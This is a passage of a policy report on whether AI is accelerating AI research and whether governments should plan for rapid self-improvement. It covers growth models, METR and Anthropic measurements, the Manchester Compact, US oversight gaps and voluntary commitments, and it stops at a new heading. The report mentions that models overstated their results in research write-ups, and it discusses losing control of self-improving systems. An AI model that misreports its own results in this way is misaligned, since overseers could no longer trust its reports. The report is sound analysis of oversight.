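Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
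|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 1 month | About 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 43 months | About 160 months |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research, and the thousandfold improvement still takes more than 13 years. So someone can believe that AI research will be fully automated without believing that it will accelerate.

The pattern in the top row can't continue forever, because it implies that software would become infinitely good after about 27 and a half months. Real software would hit some limit first, and r would fall below 1 as it approached that limit. The main safety concern is how far AI gets before that happens. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict AI will make as much progress within months as it would in many years at the current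 rate.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data because, when effort grows steadily, r is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r at about 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that covers every row of the table. The data also come from human researchers, and nobody knows whether AI systems doing research would run out of ideas at the same rate.

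### The shortage of computing power for experiments

The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which AI researchers complain about constantly. They usually have to train an AI model with an idea to find out whether it works, and better software does not produce more chips for that training.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR takes this into account with a simple formula that treats labor and computing power for experiments as about equally important. Doubling labor alone therefore multiplies research effort by only 1.4, the square root of 2. In the growth model, this halves the effect of λ when the stock of chips is fixed. If r measures the returns when labor and chips grow together, it must then exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. The company in the top row of the table would need about 105 months for its ten doublings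 instead of 19.

The limit could be tighter than that, because Cotra's formula assumes that enough labor can always make up for missing chips. If every idea needs a test run of a certain size, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that labor and computing power can substitute for each other under one version of their model, but that each is of little use without the other under a version that allows for the growing size of frontier models.

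Companies keep buying chips, so assuming a fixed stock is too pessimistic. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. AI's efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

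This is good evidence that computing power isn't a hard limit, because a company that needs less than half as much of it for each result has in effect more than doubled its chips. But these savings will run out eventually, since the choice of experiments can only improve so much, and eight tasks are too few to tell how close that point is. Anthropic expects computing power to remain a constraint. According to The Decoder, it has published a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power alone limits the pace.

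### How long a task models can finish

METR's best-known measurement, the 50 percent time horizon, is relevant to automation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise and then gave the tasks to models. The horizon describes how long the work would take a person, not how long the model runs.

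In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. METR runs these tests itself but acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free usage.

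METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long tasks take people, including cases where they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours or 62. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would be a further source of bias.

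Multiplying the length of task that AI can complete by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the models' early progress less impressive than it looked, but does little to discount recent progress, which has come from longer tasks.

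A bigger problem is that real research is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about how their staff use AI. The comparison used the models' time horizon, meaning the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

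Naam compares against extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured, and OpenAI and Google chose what to disclose. The comparison is still a serious objection to forecasts that treat a 27-hour test result as if a model could replace a researcher for three days. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models can assist researchers, because a model that reliably does an hour of someone's work can still save them that hour.

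### Anthropic's figures on code and automated research

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) covers an October securities filing in which Anthropic reported Claude's share of its code contributions. The company also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic controls these data and has a commercial interest in making Claude look productive, though a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

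More code is clearly evidence that AI is helping, but it is hard to say how much. METR's Thomas Kwa attempted an estimate in July, when Anthropic's latest figure was eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) found that under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output. He noted that others at METR disagree.

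Researchers also do work other than coding, which limits how much AI coding tools can speed up research. If coding used to take half of their time and AI made it instant, they could do at most twice as much research unless the other half also got faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its models write code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

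Kwa's argument still has some force. If the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code. Either AI also sped up the rest of their work, or they began writing code that previously wasn't worth the effort. One reader of Kwa's note suspected the latter, replying that a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

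Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, measures automation more directly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a six-level scale, from no AI to AI working alone.

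By these ratings, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent and worked fully alone in none. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from such figures. He expects Claude to lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

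The rise is too large to dismiss, but extrapolating from it is unreliable. AI probably took over the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones may take much longer to automate. Anthropic also supplied the records, the method and the model that did the grading.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

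The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but says it would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

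METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

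Outsiders cannot check much of this, including the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it gave METR a plausible motive for doing so, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

An earlier document is a reason to treat Anthropic's public statements on this subject with caution. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of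 the leading indicators in the private report.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic was telling investors by November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

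### Other explanations for the faster pace

OpenAI's history suggests another cause. In November, a pseudonymous writer pointed out on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. That year the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Coding agents were still too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, by a similar amount. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

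METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI's help influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress has stayed fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. If the cause is a new training method, the pace should rise once and then hold, whereas a working feedback loop should keep raising it.

The size of the change depends on which model marks the start of the new trend. Anthropic's scores jumped when it finished Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, gives the company's own estimates. If the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28.

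METR's newer data, which include unreleased models, make it hard to argue that Mythos was the only change. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. METR gets only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

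Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection, in *General capability*, that benchmarks can rank models but cannot establish that AI is improving twice as fast. Nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same amount of extra ability, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. The choice of scale can decide whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tests for acceleration, takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons because that makes progress roughly linear. Measured in plain hours, the same steady doubling looks like constant acceleration.

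So "twice as fast" means only twice as many AECI points a year. But the scores had followed a nearly straight line for a long time before they bent, and a poor scale does not by itself explain the timing of the change.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. A model's ability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it, and AI speeds up only the software. To double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labor is only half of what produces better software in her formula, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They have also been using up easy ideas more quickly for several months, so she raises the figure to roughly 10.

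Cotra stresses that this number is very uncertain. It is also surprising, because in April Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that the company's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. Newer models could explain some of the difference, but it is just as likely that one of the estimates is badly off. For example, if Cotra's formula gives too much weight to experiments, a smaller boost to labor would be enough.

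Cotra notes that her figure is consistent with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That should count for very little, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

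Cotra's calculation includes arguments both for and against acceleration. When AI first takes over research, effort jumps and progress speeds up, even if r is below 1. Researchers then use up ideas faster, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Both sides of the debate about r would therefore expect a single doubling of the pace early on. Cotra thinks the boost will grow fast enough, because each new model helps more than the last, and that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But no one has yet observed the continuing rise this requires.

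### Can models decide what to research?

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers. Developers can train models on these tasks by checking answers automatically, which is much harder for decisions such as which research direction to pursue. METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to check this way. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said this did not surprise him.

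In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent one.

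In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The sample is small, but the combination of competent engineering and unacceptable research fits what METR and Epoch AI found.

In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing experiments, which seems to contradict these findings. Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that failed Epoch AI's test, which may partly explain the difference. The tests also measure different skills. A model can be good at picking the next experiment on a given question long before it is good at finding a new idea.

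It is unclear how much AI research needs new ideas. Much of it consists of adjusting a training method, running it and seeing whether the score goes up, which a computer can check automatically. If most progress comes from such work, models could speed it up a great deal without any talent for choosing research directions, though they would use a lot of chips. Models' weak test results can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

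### What nobody has measured

The table lists the claim each piece of evidence bears on and who controlled the data.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | Who controlled the data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Automation, for tasks with checkable answers | METR, with access and tokens from AI companies |
| Anthropic's code figures | Assistance | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's ratings of its own research | Assistance and automation | Anthropic, with Claude as the grader |
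| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Assistance, and the start of a possible acceleration | Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence |
| *TasteVal* | Automation, and whether scarce chips would limit acceleration | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Epoch AI's invention test | Automation | Epoch AI |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Automation | Kirgis and colleagues, with the original authors as judges |

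The evidence is strongest for AI assistance, though nobody has a good estimate of how much it speeds up work. METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial comparing programmers' work with and without AI, but concluded that the new data were unreliable. More programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who declined were probably the ones AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not tell from the trial by how much.

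No company has run a better experiment on its own staff or published enough of its records for outsiders to see which improvements came from AI. Outsiders also have no detailed assessment of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer to compare with METR's work on Anthropic, so they can't tell whether the whole industry has sped up or mainly one company.

Nobody has measured r for research done by AI, because no company has yet handed its research over to AI. The estimates from human research would still be useful if they were narrower, but to narrow them economists would need to know how much computing power companies use for experiments, how many ideas they test and how much each success improves their models. Companies keep most of that secret.

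CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. An extreme acceleration may also be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. In the example at the start of this section, the first doubling takes three months whether r is 1.2 or 0.7. The second takes about 2.7 months if r is 1.2 and 4 months if r is 0.7, a difference that would be easy to miss with measurements as rough as AECI.

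## Whether government should plan for rapid self-improvement

If nobody can confirm an acceleration until it is well under way, governments have to decide whether to prepare for one before they know it is coming. None of the Trump administration's main policy documents addresses that decision. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the issue on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

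### What American officials have said

The most direct statement by a Trump official is well over a year old. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The post appears in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, "leaving others in the dust, and quickly achieving a godlike superintelligence". He saw the opposite happening. The leading models had similar benchmark scores and were specializing in different skills, and companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".

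He was right about that, but it is weaker evidence than he wanted. If companies are still overtaking one another, none of them has had a rapid take-off yet. A take-off would have been surprising, since by Anthropic's own ratings Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research and development even in February 2026. A close race also doesn't rule out acceleration, because several companies could automate their research at about the same time and stay level while all of them sped up. That would ease the fear of one company dominating everyone else, but it would not help people control the models.

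Sacks was also less certain than his opening line suggests. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as adding, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the former AI czar, though he has since joined the Super Intelligence Force.

Other officials have discussed related subjects but not self-improvement itself. When the companies signed the Accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump has largely brushed aside technology leaders' warnings, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Force's request for advice on "model control and accountability" could cover self-improvement, but neither the topics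 the Force announced in October nor CAISI's instructions to study "demonstrable risks" mention it by name.

This silence is a problem even if Sacks was right. He gave reasons that others could check against later evidence, which they can't do if officials keep their views private or have never considered the question.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham was responding to a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body, had sent him the day before. Its two signatories wrote that companies had begun using AI to help develop new models, and that there was evidence this had sped up progress. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham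 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the letter. OpenAI reports that its researchers direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has put in its "High" category for self-improvement. These figures are self-reported, and hours of agent work are a poor measure of results because an agent can spend a day on something a researcher would have dropped after ten minutes.

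Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
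3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presented the Compact as a response to self-improvement, but none of its guardrails would limit self-improvement. A company could automate all of its research and still comply, as long as people could intervene. How much the Compact would restrain anyone depends on standards that the AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

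The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump is unlikely to welcome the idea. In September he spoke against controls on AI at the United Nations. Hours later, Burnham offered Britain there as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The two governments are closer on substance than these speeches suggest. American companies have already promised Trump internal monitoring and outside auditors, which covers much of the first and third guardrails. The second would be the main change for Washington, because under the Accord the auditors report their findings to a company's own board.

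### The argument for planning

Even a modest chance of rapid self-improvement is enough to justify planning if the harm could be very large, the warning would be short and preparation costs little.

The danger of self-improvement comes from people losing control of the resulting systems. Self-improvement is not dangerous by itself, as Scribner (2026) points out in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes two ways automated research could cause trouble. First, abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could arrive sooner, before anyone had measured them or built safeguards. Second, as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next, so an unnoticed fault in one model might carry over to its successors.

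The case for acting early depends mostly on warning time. The institute's letter to Burnham cautioned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". In the growth model, if r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes three months, the first five doublings take about a year and the next five take less than seven months. If officials needed five doublings to be sure of the acceleration, and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act that same day, companies' first safety plans would be due a year later, after the software had improved more than thirtyfold again.

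An administration can act faster than Congress. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, for example, took effect immediately. But officials had to improvise it, which is a reason to prepare.

### The argument against

Skeptics can point out that the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and that it has not happened. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks recent advances in programming, mathematics and research have made self-improvement plausible, but argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead. Without such frameworks, it is hard for the government to prepare.

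Salvaggio also questions the word "self" in "self-improvement", since Claude isn't improving itself when it writes code for a future model, and it relies on Anthropic's staff, chips and money. This usefully corrects the idea of a lone machine rewriting its own mind. It matters less for policy, because AI progress could still accelerate if the process involves a whole company.

Many of the forecasters have a financial interest in being believed. akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares in November, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A story about AI that builds better AI can only help it reach that valuation. But skepticism about motives should extend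 to everyone. Sacks is a technology investor. The British government's latest budget included £500 million for AI testing and cyber defense, so the AI Security Institute benefits when ministers are worried.

Another worry is that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and was still renewing it 75 years later. A power to halt AI research would be useful to a president for reasons unrelated to safety.

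Planning also takes people away from present problems. CAISI has a small budget and needs the same few experts to test models for hacking ability. Burnham's speech came days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that AI tools had probably enabled. But some of this planning would also help with present problems. A team that understood how companies use their models internally might have spotted the carelessly set up test environments behind the break-ins of summer 2026.

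### An illustrative calculation

Putting numbers on both arguments shows where they conflict. Let p be the chance that rapid self-improvement begins in the next five years, h the chance that it then causes a disaster if the government has done nothing, s the share of that danger a policy removes, and L the loss from the disaster. Then:

expected benefit = p × h × s × L

The table uses made-up values of 5 percent for p, 10 percent for h, and $10 trillion for L, which is about a third of annual US output. It compares a preparation program with a one-year slowdown in AI development. The program would cost $100 million a year for five years, the budget that the Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI. The slowdown is assumed to cost 1 percent of US output because a year of AI's gains would be lost.

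| | Preparation | One-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.5 billion | $300 billion |
| Share of the danger removed (s) | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Expected benefit | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Value of p at which the policy breaks even | 0.5 percent | 60 percent |

On these numbers, preparation is worth ten times its cost and the slowdown is worth a twelfth of its cost. Distrust of the forecasters hardly affects the case for preparation. Someone who thought Clark's 60 percent was a hundred times too high would still be left with 0.6 percent, which is just enough. (Clark was forecasting full automation, which need not be rapid, so a larger discount might be fair.)

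The value of preparing now depends much more on warning time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the government would get a clear warning in time to prepare. Preparing now then helps only in the other 10 percent of cases, so its benefit falls to $0.5 billion, which only equals its cost. The same happens if preparation removes 1 percent of the danger instead of 10, which is possible because nobody knows what works.

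The danger of lasting powers can also reverse the answer. If the program gave officials emergency powers, and there were a 5 percent chance that they would misuse them at a cost of $100 billion, the expected cost would be $5 billion, which would cancel the whole benefit. The risk of misuse is a strong objection to creating new powers but a weak one to collecting information.

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss it might prevent. With p at 5 percent, a slowdown breaks even if the disaster would cost $120 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. People who fear human extinction think the loss would be far greater, so they can support a slowdown without believing that disaster is likely. But a large enough loss would justify almost any policy against almost any imaginable catastrophe. Anyone who argues this way therefore needs evidence that p is nearer to 5 percent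 than to 0.005 percent, and that evidence is thin.

### What a live possibility would justify

Two people can agree that rapid self-improvement is a live possibility and still support very different policies.

Monitoring is the easiest option. CAISI could ask companies for measurements they already make. OpenAI counts hours of agent work, while Anthropic rates how far Claude leads each kind of task, so nobody can compare or combine their figures. Agreeing on a common measure would need no new law and would not commit the government to anything else.

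Requiring companies to report internal deployment would get the same information from those that would rather not share it. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries would be a start, but they would not cover the share of a company's research done by AI. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence.

The government could agree on triggers, deciding now what it would do if some measurement passed a set level. For example, if AI came to lead most of a company's research, outside evaluators might get access to the company's internal models. This ought to suit skeptics of rapid self-improvement, because if they are right, the measurement will never reach that level. It also limits the danger of panic, since officials would choose their response while they were calm. Congress could give the policy an expiry date.

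Companies already have triggers of this kind, such as OpenAI's "High" category and Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. But each company measures whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it would bear the consequences of finding that it had. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold show why a government trigger would need someone outside the company to do the measuring.

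Limits are the most demanding step. In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on companies' use of self-improvement. Brakel wrote it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Amodei's speed limit and Casar's proposed ban are also limits of this kind. The calculation suggests that limits are justified only by a high probability or a very large loss. They also depend on what others do, and Conitzer analyzes the choice as a game in which both sides decide at the same time whether to start self-improvement.

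### Where routine automation ends

Triggers and limits both require a definition of rapid self-improvement. Developers have long used software to build software, so the definition should be narrow enough that using a coding assistant does not trigger an emergency response.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, has started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. IST writes that there is "no consensus on what signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action, or development pauses". Its staff plan to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to develop thresholds, along with procedures for raising the alarm when a system crosses one. In the first article in the series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger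 safeguards.

IST's definition of self-improvement provides a rough test with three conditions. An AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code, the changes must make it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must make further improvements, so that the gains compound. A model that fixes a bug in a company's website meets none of these conditions. A model that finds a better training method for its successor meets the first two, but it meets the third only if the successor finds further improvements of its own.

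The UK AI Security Institute defines self-improvement more narrowly than IST does. In its primer, the institute usually reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention, and calls everything short of that "AI R&D automation". A statutory trigger based on this definition might not apply until humans were no longer involved, and might never apply if a company kept up token approvals. A trigger based on IST's definition could apply much earlier, perhaps too early, since IST thinks self-improvement is already emerging inside frontier companies.

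IST also expects self-improvement to arrive gradually, through better tools and ways of coordinating agents as well as better models. If so, officials who test one model at a time could miss it. According to ai-monitor's account of the British letter, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Testing a single agent would not reveal what such a group can do, which depends partly on how the company organizes it.

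The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also has ties to one side of this debate, since the Future of Life Institute, which wants limits now, supports its project. In IST's launch announcement, Hamza Chaudhry predicts that self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days". No evidence so far comes close to establishing that, and a threshold designed for that pace would be of little use in a slower acceleration, which is easier to imagine and would leave more time to act.

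### Would federal officials see a model that never leaves the company?

Self-improvement would begin with models that a company uses for its own research, possibly long before releasing them. The table shows whether the main federal measures would alert the government to such a model.

| Measure | What sets it in motion | Would officials learn of a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 review | A developer's offer of early access before a planned release | Only if the developer asks whether the model is likely to qualify |
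| CAISI testing | An agreement with the developer | Only if the developer shares the model |
| Export controls | Access by a foreign person | Perhaps, if foreign staff use it; not if only Americans do |
| The Accord | The company's own promise | No; auditors and directors might, but they report inside the company |
| Warnings to the Super Intelligence Force | A breach, hack, jailbreak or similar problem | Only if something goes wrong and the company reports it |

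None of these measures would reliably reveal the model. Even if a developer offered it for review under Order 14409, the NSA would measure its skill at hacking, not at AI research. The Accord comes closest, because it covers training as well as deployment. But a director who learned that AI was doing most of the company's research might see this as good news, and would have no duty to tell the government.

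A company might keep a model internal for six months for innocent reasons, such as having too few chips to serve customers. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that public models can complete roughly triples in that time. Officials who first see the model at its release could therefore be six months behind the research it has already helped with. Reviews tied to release may also encourage such delays, because companies have known since June 2026 that releasing a powerful model can bring a government letter, and no company has received one for using a model internally.

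Biden's revoked order covered this earlier stage because it required companies to report their training plans whether or not they meant to release the model. The closest current equivalent is California's internal-use summaries, which companies send to the state rather than the federal government.

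## Whether voluntary commitments are enough

No federal rule requires a company to tell officials about a model it uses only internally, so officials rely heavily on companies to keep their voluntary commitments. The main commitments are now those in the Accord of September 2026.

A voluntary system needs promises clear enough that people can agree on whether a company has kept them, and someone other than the company to check. A company that breaks a promise also has to lose money, customers or reputation. Otherwise, companies that keep their promises fall behind competitors that break them.

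### The Accord's design

The Accord's promise to keep models from hacking is fairly clear, because the owner of a hacked system can often detect the break-in. Most of the other promises are vaguer. A company could satisfy the promise of "controls" on alignment with a team of fifty or with one engineer and a dashboard. The signatories also don't yet have a common standard that an auditor could apply.

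Each company also chooses, and presumably pays, its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could judge controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but readers can confirm these omissions in the Accord's one-page text.

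Public companies pay the accountants who audit their books, so an AI audit isn't disqualified just because the developer pays for it. But in 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress barred those accountants from selling many other services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect their work. Nobody inspects AI auditors, though the FRONTIER Act would have the government license those who audit the largest developers.

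Because the auditors report to the company's own board, customers and members of Congress might never hear about an unfavorable audit. Desai also worries that if an auditor agrees to a narrow scope and finds nothing wrong, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, so she wants reports to state what the audit did not cover.

Under the Accord, nobody outside the company can stop a release. Determined directors could make managers wait, but a competitor would be preparing its next model in the meantime.

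The Accord has no penalty for breaking a promise, though some laws might provide one. If a company copies its Accord promises into the safety plan that California requires it to publish, the state attorney general can sue when it breaks them. A company that lies to investors about its audits could also face a lawsuit. But a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague promise, and California could not enforce its law if Congress preempted it.

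### How companies kept the 2023 promises

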